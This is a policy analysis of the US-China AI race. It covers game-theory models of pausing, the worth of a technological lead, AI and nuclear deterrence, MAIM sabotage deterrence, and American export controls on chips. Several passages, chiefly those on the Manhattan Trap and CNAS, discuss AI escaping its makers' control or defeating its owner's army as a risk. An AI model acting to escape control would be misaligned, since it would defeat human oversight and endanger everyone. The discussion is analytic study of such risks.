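Roussel and his colleagues base the risk of racing on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is a reasonable way to choose a number, but the results depend on it. At parity, with the other values unchanged, the thresholds are:

| Risk from racing | Mutual pause holds from | Lone pause pays from |
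|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the model, a more dangerous race makes a mutual pause easier to keep but a lone pause harder to justify. This is because each extra point of risk adds a point of speed, so a country that pauses while its rival takes huge risks falls far behind. In reality, some safety measures take almost no time, and some reckless shortcuts save very little.

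The model also gives both countries the same risk. In practice, AI developers often believe they are safer than their competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points to Elon Musk, who founded xAI partly to correct what he saw as the failings of OpenAI and Google. Governments may think the same way. If American officials believed a Chinese superintelligence was much more likely to escape control than an American one, a greater fear of losing control would give them a reason to hurry.

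Officials could also accept the risk knowingly. Rendall and colleagues expect that some might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the example, equal countries would tolerate such a chance if they put C below 1.6.

### Races that last for years

Governments can watch each other and change course, but the games so far allow only one choice. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, in which case both countries earn something from the AI they already have. If each country has to settle on one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when

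((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < return from mutual restraint − return from accelerating alone

The returns here are for a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to earn only 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone, but if the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 1 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, and the belief that AGI is close can by itself make a race more likely.

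Restraint may not earn more than racing, since a company that releases a better model sooner usually makes more money. Abraham and her colleagues show that a country may still resist a quick gain if it knows that its rival will respond by accelerating for good. But this threat works only if the rival notices in time that the country has sped up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more detailed model of a long race, with the same basic pattern. Two companies develop increasingly capable AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. A disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced company's AI exceeds what safety research can handle. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

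Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a permanent race is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. Between these cutoffs, both outcomes are stable, as in a trust dilemma. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up so that g was 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Better safety research would therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well as make AI safer.

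The paper suggests its results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in the paper care only about their own profits, so governments that also cared about the public should find restraint easier. But governments may have more to hide. If new AI models stay secret for a while, a country that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

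In *Racing to Ruin*, each side also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, while two sensible rivals almost always stop if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection doesn't always help. A side that expects to learn quickly when its rival has stopped may prefer to stop second, and if both sides wait, neither stops.

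### Parity and the time to respond

A pause may also be more fragile when the two countries are equal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, using numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

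If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The catch-up time also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, even the original follower, which has less compute than the leader, could catch up in less than six months. Gan finds that two countries may be unable to sustain a pause even when both would gain from it, if the required monitoring eventually costs more than the pause is worth to either country.

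This weakens the case for parity in the model by Roussel and his colleagues. Equal countries may both find a pause worthwhile at a lower C, but each has less time to react if the other cheats. China's chip shortage may therefore help stabilise a pause. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, including that compute doubles every six months, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

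Countries may also be able to sabotage each other, not just race or pause. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this as a game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the one-round version each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

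### Countries are not single minds

These models all treat a country or a company as one decision-maker. Roussel and his colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election every four years may not choose what is best for the country over 20 years. Companies complicate the picture even more, because they also race against other companies in their own country.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. It assumes, based on an AI Futures Project scenario, that three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. It estimates that they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates,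 and the gap between the two figures shows how strong the resulting pressure to race could be.

If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit than it would from a rule that applied to every company. So even if China stopped, American companies would still have reasons to race each other. A deal between Washington and Beijing would need domestic rules on both sides to have much effect.

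Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. China's open-weight companies fall far short of this, since they release finished models, and only after a delay.

There is little evidence about how real people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. People who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. In a planned comparison of higher and lower levels of risk, the researchers did not find the difference they were looking for.

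The experiment tested volunteers rather than heads of government, and the dangers were imaginary. Still, the first result suggests that the follower is the greater worry, as in the "Subversion" outcome, and the second fits poorly with models in which countries stop racing once the danger is great enough.

### Whether fear of losing control is rising

Roussel and his colleagues argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. They first cite warnings from experts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and more than 30,000 people signed. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear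 war.

Polls suggest that many people agree. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was proven safe and controllable.

As evidence about governments, they cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed the following month, and the AI safety institutes that several countries then set up. More recent events could be added to this list. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing development.

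This is good evidence that concern has grown among Western experts and AI executives, but weaker evidence about the people who would decide whether to slow down. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and has since rejected calls to slow down. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and commissioned one of the polls. This makes the evidence less independent than it looks, though it doesn't mean the polls are wrong.

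The polls also measure only whether people are worried about AI, whereas C compares losing control with losing to a rival. Amodei fears both, and the two fears can grow together. If a government's fear of its rival rises as fast as its fear of AI, C stays the same and so does the case for racing.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the West. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its regulators listed loss of control as a risk in 2025, so Chinese officials know about the danger. Neither fact shows how China's leaders would weigh the danger against an American victory. Their view may matter most, because China is the follower. In the example with a lead of 0.2, American fear alone could lead the United States to pause once it put C at 1.4, but both countries would pause only if China put C at 3.6.

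## What a lead would be worth, and whether a rival would tolerate it

How hard a country races depends on what it thinks the winner will gain. Americans who favour racing usually expect that gain to be very large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. Amodei wrote the same year that democracies might use AI to secure an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving America without an equal.

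A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The American lead in public models is about six months, and it would become decisive only if four things happened in turn. First, AI would have to speed up AI research enough to widen the gap. Second, China would have to fail to copy or steal the results. Third, the United States would have to turn them into weapons or wealth before China caught up. Fourth, those weapons would have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. Dominance would then be unlikely, but few governments would ignore a one-in-four chance of being dominated by a rival.

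### From faster research to usable power

The case for the first step is that AI that does AI research helps build better AI, which then does the research faster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century's progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

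But the leader would still have only about six months to use its advantage. The follower would go through the same acceleration when it reached the same point, perhaps somewhat later if it had less compute. A wide gap in ability gives lasting dominance only if the leader can use that time to stop the follower from reaching that point.

Theft could shorten the interval. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the paper with Rendall, argued in 2025 that espionage might make any advantage short-lived. A model is a file, and whoever steals it gets the results of the research without repeating it. Theft would not make the two countries equal, though, because a country with a fifth of the compute could run far fewer copies of the stolen model.

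Putting the results to use also takes time. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, imagines an AI that produces a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and train the armed forces, which means thousands of small decisions by people with different knowledge and goals. He suspects that the country that gains most will be the one that best reorganises its arms industry, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also thinks that the military advantages of coming first are easy to overstate. A superintelligence might be able to run the factories itself, which is the usual reply, but it would need robots, materials and electricity, and China is ahead in industrial robots and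 electricity.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries. AGI could raise economic growth and production, give one country more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape control, or have political effects that follow from any of these. Loss of control would hurt the country that reached AGI first, and the political effects might too, since AGI could damage social cohesion at home. To gain power, a country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS warns that this will sometimes be unworkable.

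### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons let a much weaker state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its enemy's. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and the new kind to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war.

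To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it. Even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because the evidence would not exist. The rival could also make a first strike harder by using decoys or moving its weapons at random. A missile defence would encourage the rival to deliver its weapons in other ways.

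The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view. Military planners have long considered a strike on an enemy's nuclear forces, which could begin and end a war within hours, and a wide gap in AI might make one feasible. A paper from OpenAI gives the example of undersea sensing. Navies design nuclear-armed submarines to stay hidden for decades. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the world would have a century's worth of advances by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol.

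Rendall and colleagues object more generally that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection. He writes that if we may imagine any power that physics allows, no policy can protect us, and racing for such powers would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

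Fearon has the better argument for the first months or years after a breakthrough, when a leader would have to risk the country's cities on an untested plan. Over a decade or more, his argument depends on countermeasures keeping up, and the submarine example shows why they might not. It also applies only to the survival and vital interests of states with nuclear weapons. A country with much better AI could therefore have a very large advantage without having a decisive one, because it could still defeat states without nuclear weapons or win territory that its nuclear rival did not think worth the risk.

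### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. Americans who want a race usually make the same assumptions. The paper argues that racing is disastrous if these assumptions are true, and gives three reasons.

The first danger is war. A system that could cancel China's nuclear deterrent would threaten the Chinese state's existence, and once it was finished, China could no longer deter the United States. China would therefore have reason to attack before then. China could steal poorly guarded American research and keep pace, but better security would make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

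If the project survived, its makers might lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they think it would be both worse and more likely if the AI gave its owner a decisive advantage. It would be worse because an AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because the AI would have to improve extremely fast to gain such a lead over all other armies and AI systems, which would leave very little time to develop and test ways of controlling it.

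Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could make a coup in Washington much easier. A race increases this risk because the work has to be quick and secret.

The paper concludes that the two countries are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. One of its examples shows that restraint might require only a little trust. In it, an American government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance of facing a Chinese one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if inspections cut the Chinese risk to 5 per cent, the same government would be safer holding back.

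### Which premises can be denied

Fearon would reject the first premise, that superintelligence would be decisive. Rejecting it removes China's reason to attack, but also the main reason for the United States to race. An intermediate view is that superintelligence would be very valuable but would not threaten anyone's survival. A country could then race for it without provoking a war. This view suits people who want America to win markets, but they would have to stop saying that the free world's survival depends on winning the race.

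The premise that governments understand the stakes is weaker than it seems. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China has not noticed the importance of superintelligence, the United States has no need to race against it. An American official could reply that China will notice eventually, so the United States should get ahead before it does. This is a serious gap in the argument, because Chinese government plans contain so little about superintelligence. But the official would still have to explain how an American project could go unnoticed until it was finished, when American companies announce their aims and build data centres that are visible to satellites.

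The conclusion depends most on the assumption that states want safety rather than dominance. A government that cares only about survival gains nothing by accepting a 10 per cent risk of destruction for a 90 per cent chance of ruling the world if it could be safe without the bet. A more ambitious government might take the bet even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The argument therefore works well against people who say they want to race in self-defence, but is less reassuring about a president who says the winner will gain a decisive global advantage.

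People who are confident about AI safety can also argue that a fast project is unlikely to escape control. But they have already said that the system could defeat any army, so it is harder for them to deny how bad an escape would be.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a rival has good reason to attack a project close to superintelligence, fear of that attack might stop anyone from starting such a project. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed in March 2025.

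Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country on the verge of superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Its rivals have a strong motive to disable the project, and probably the means, because large AI projects are easier to damage than to protect. Each government can foresee this, so none dares to try for a monopoly. They think the world is already close to this state of mutual deterrence, and that it could be stable if governments work to maintain it.

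Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack, which nobody could miss. Under MAIM, it instead threatens to act before the event it fears, in response to research that may look like ordinary business.

The first problem is therefore detecting how far along a rival's project is. CNAS suggests that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that governments be more open about their data centres, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a very large project would be hard to hide. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence, and better algorithms may eventually make the largest ones unnecessary.

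The **threshold** for action is just as unclear. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, no single one justifies an attack, and a government that waits for certainty may wait too long. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond at each stage. This would help, though a rival would then also know how far it could safely go. The best threshold may be the point at which AI research runs almost without people, because the fear is that such research would produce a sudden lead. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most willing to risk war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

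An attack could also **escalate**, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and the country whose project was attacked might hit back. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI facilities to be far from cities, and want each side to have milder responses it can use before severe ones. A limited, deniable attack is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent because a threat works only if the other side knows who is making it.

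Rendall and colleagues also say it is unclear whether sabotage would work, citing critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in April 2025 that it probably wouldn't. If an attack delayed a project by only a few months, the attacker would have to repeat it, risking war each time. Repeated attacks would resemble the mutual sabotage in Root's model.

MAIM would also restrain the United States more than China as long as America leads. Washington might accept this if it feared losing control of its own AI systems. An administration that expected to win would have more reason to protect its projects until China could no longer carry out its threat.

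### Whether either country would attack

States have gone to war before because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would increase or reduce the pressure for such an attack over AGI. Drawing on that study, Rendall and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over a smaller change in the balance of power than the one Aschenbrenner expects.

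Karl Mueller of RAND points out in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND that what leaders believe matters more than what is true, so an attack to prevent a decisive advantage could happen even if Fearon is right that no such advantage exists. But China may have little interest in attacking. It could let the Americans make the expensive discoveries, steal or copy what it needs, and then try to put AI to better use than they do, in which case it would want American research to continue. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

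Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A country can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer something that makes peace more attractive, such as openness or shared technology. Protection is expensive, and it does not deter an attack with almost no downside for the attacker, because even a small chance of success would make it worthwhile. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible. Making peace more attractive avoids these problems but requires the leading country to give up part of its lead.

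RAND has also tested how Americans might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise called *Two Moonshots*, in which participants advised an imaginary president. They first learned that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for support.

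Over six runs, the participants' advice depended largely on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures to act fast enough. People who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI really gave a lasting advantage. Six discussions among Americans are not a basis for predicting what a president would do, and they are no evidence about Beijing. But they suggest that an untested belief about the value of a lead could decide whether the United States chose confrontation or a deal.

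### Taiwan

An AI race makes a war over Taiwan more likely because the two countries already quarrel over the island and its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Export controls keep most of the best chips from China, so a blockade or war that stopped production would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. Chinese leaders who feared a permanent American lead might see this as one more reason to act. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, though, so a halt in production could weaken the United States over several years but would not stop a project that was months from completion.

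AI could also change how a war over Taiwan is fought. According to Fearon, American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and better targeting could help China in the opening stage of an invasion. On the whole, though, he expects AI to favour defenders, because an invader has to cross open ground where better sensors can find it. Neither effect would neutralise anyone's nuclear weapons. But Taiwan has none, so its safety depends partly on how much risk the United States would take to defend it, and China may care more about the island.

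A war that began for other reasons could also lead to attacks on AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either country might target the other's AI industry to weaken it or to pressure its government.

### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself safe whoever gets to AGI first. It would do this by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as each gained forces that could survive an attack.

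Frelinger and Mueller's strategy conflicts with MAIM, although both borrow from nuclear strategy. MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, while Frelinger and Mueller want to make them resilient. If their strategy succeeded, China would have less reason to launch a surprise attack, but it would also lose its means of stopping an American bid for superintelligence. Whether that is safer depends on how much a lead is worth. If Fearon is right that both countries can live with a rival that comes first, resilience removes a cause of war. But if Aschenbrenner is right, the country that is behind could save itself only with a much larger attack.

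In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also for RAND, Michael Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This makes sense because restraint would do what MAIM relies on fear to do. Unlike Rideout, the combination requires the two governments to talk to each other.

### An unwritten agreement

If both governments held back from superintelligence because each feared the other's response, they would be following an unwritten rule. Nuclear deterrence worked this way for decades before June 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union formally agreed to reduce the incentives for a first strike. In that sense, MAIM would be a bilateral regime that the two governments monitored by spying and enforced by sabotage.

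MAIM would be a poor rule because the two sides would not have agreed on what it forbids, so each could interpret it in its own favour. A government under suspicion would have no accepted way to prove its innocence and would gain nothing by trying. Miles Brundage, in another chapter for Perry World House and RAND, contrasts a threat to enforce agreed safety standards with a pre-emptive strike, which the lack of such standards helps make more likely. An attack under MAIM would currently be a pre-emptive strike.

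The regime would also forbid very little. It would not restrict military AI or ordinary frontier models, and it would not prevent an accident with a system that nobody had recognised as dangerous. Its most useful effect might be to give both governments a reason to negotiate. Even without inspections, each could tell the other which kinds of AI research it would treat as an attempt to gain a decisive advantage. If they were clear about this, each would be less likely to provoke the other by mistake.

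## Governing AI alone: a dominant country's rules and one country's restraint

Either government can make rules for AI without waiting for the other. It can try to get so far ahead that its rival must accept its terms, or it can limit its own AI and risk being overtaken. Washington has worked hard to get ahead and has made little attempt to limit its own AI. Both approaches depend on the American lead, which is now about six months in public models.

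### Lead first, negotiate later

*Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains the best-known version of the plan for imposed rules. The United States and its allies would first build a clear lead. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on who may build such systems. Aschenbrenner expected China to agree because it would have no better option, and he hoped the offer would prevent a last-minute attack.

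In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants to start with a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety tests and defend each other against hostile AI. The coalition would gradually admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

Aschenbrenner's offer to Beijing would leave the Communist Party alone within China, while Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression. The party already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, so it would have to change how it rules to join. It might accept Aschenbrenner's terms under pressure, but it would see Amodei's as a demand for surrender.

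Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) adds dates and numbers to the plan. In its first scenario, Washington tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match an American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030, and democracies write the rules in the meantime. In the second scenario, Washington does neither. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but China gains more from them by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic writes that a lead would help democracies get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, but doesn't specify the terms.

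Anthropic would profit from this policy. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and its third recommendation, government support for exports of American AI, would bring it customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company was already winning the commercial race, preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. None of this makes the plan wrong, but Anthropic's claims about export controls deserve the same suspicion as Nvidia's.

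The plan can work only if the lead lasts, China doesn't act before the lead is complete, and the United States then uses it to make AI safer.

### Whether the lead could grow to a year or two

A lead of 12 to 24 months would be two to four times the present one. If China is six months behind at the end of 2026 and American progress continues at a steady rate, China would have to advance at three-quarters of the American speed for the gap to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, and at only a quarter of that speed for it to reach 24 months.

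Recent trends support the lower end of Anthropic's range at best. If Anthropic and Z.ai kept improving at their July 2026 rates on Epoch AI's index, the gap between them would be almost 15 months by the end of 2028. Leaving out Mythos Preview lowers Anthropic's rate and reduces the projected gap to less than nine months.

Anthropic expects compute to widen America's lead, and cites a study which estimates that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. But a large advantage in compute has so far produced only a small lead in models. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. If it is right, stopping these should make the lead grow, but the lead will grow more slowly if the main reason is that Chinese engineers have learnt to build good models with less compute.

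Even a two-year lead might not be enough for America to dictate terms. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. But America's lead in the first scenario is shorter than three years, and China would have nuclear weapons.

### Whether China would wait

A public plan to get far ahead and then set the terms gives Beijing years of warning. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The worst response would be war, which a threatened government might choose for the reasons described in the previous section. China also has milder options, such as stealing models, pooling its chips or cutting off materials that American industry needs.

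China has already used its control of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets, motors and many weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on exporting them. Within weeks Washington agreed to suspend for a year a rule that had extended American export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each country controls something the other needs, which makes it harder for either to impose rules.

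The main promise in Aschenbrenner's deal is also hard to believe. China would give up its own attempt at superintelligence in return for non-interference by a country it could no longer resist, and a later president could break the promise with few consequences. Beijing would have good reason to bargain earlier, while it still had leverage. The United States would get less favourable terms from an earlier deal, but both sides would have the power to defend it.

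Anthropic replies that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. A stronger country does usually get better terms. But an advantage deters only once it exists, and China would be most tempted to act just before then. Washington might reduce this danger by not announcing that it wants to dominate, and it could still withhold chips from China. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that describing the contest in aggressively adversarial terms leads to good outcomes.

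### What the leader would do with the lead

Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies release models too early and makes governments afraid to regulate, so a bigger lead over China should leave more room for caution. This argument is unconvincing because American companies also race each other, and Amodei himself writes that the leading ones are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-year lead over China would not stop OpenAI from overtaking Anthropic, or give either company a commercial reason to spend the extra time on safety.

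The government could give them one by law, but so far it has treated American models mainly as national assets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency in 2026 to help with offensive hacking, presumably against China and Iran. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models.

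That order applied to citizens of allied countries too. Amodei's coalition is supposed to attract members by sharing technology with them, and a democracy that could lose access at short notice would have less reason to join.

The United States could use a lead in AI to improve safety, but for now its lead is too short, China has ways to respond, and no federal law requires AI companies to slow down when they are ahead.

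### What export controls cover

Export controls are Washington's main tool for building a lead. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. It later extended the controls to more chips, servers that contain them and more of the machines that make them. Some of the rules also cover foreign products made with American technology.

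American policy has changed direction several times. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last days, set up worldwide licensing for chips and added controls on the weights of some closed models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export advanced chips. Around the same time, the administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

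Until November 2026 the rules also had a large gap. They covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their best models this way in South-East Asia.

### The November rule

BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains how the rule works.

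The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is very few for training a frontier model. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need about 19 months to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and more than 50 years for xAI's Grok 4.

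The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't escape it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, and it applies when an owner repurposes chips after buying them.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule can't have had much effect on Chinese models by early December 2026.

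BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The licence requirement may reduce smuggling, but it leaves Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies, outside a supply chain that Amodei wants democracies to share.

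BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such an arrangement (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also led trade talks with China, so the people who wrote the restriction may be the ones who would trade it away. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule as protection for America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*).

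### Where the controls leak

Smuggling is the oldest way around American export controls. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At typical prices, this one alleged scheme would have supplied roughly 40,000 to 65,000 advanced chips, a large number compared with the 200,000 weaker chips that Huawei could make in 2025 at most. Anthropic also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

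The November rule still allows some renting of compute. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of them passing the limit. It could use them to serve customers or run many small experiments, but it could not easily train one large model, because the sites would have to work together and would then count as linked. The rule also depends on what the seller knows, which gives sellers a reason not to ask many questions.

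Chinese factories can still buy and maintain some older chipmaking machines, though Anthropic wants to stop this. Distillation lets China benefit from American compute without importing chips. Washington has also chosen to license some chip exports to China.

### What the controls have done to Chinese laboratories

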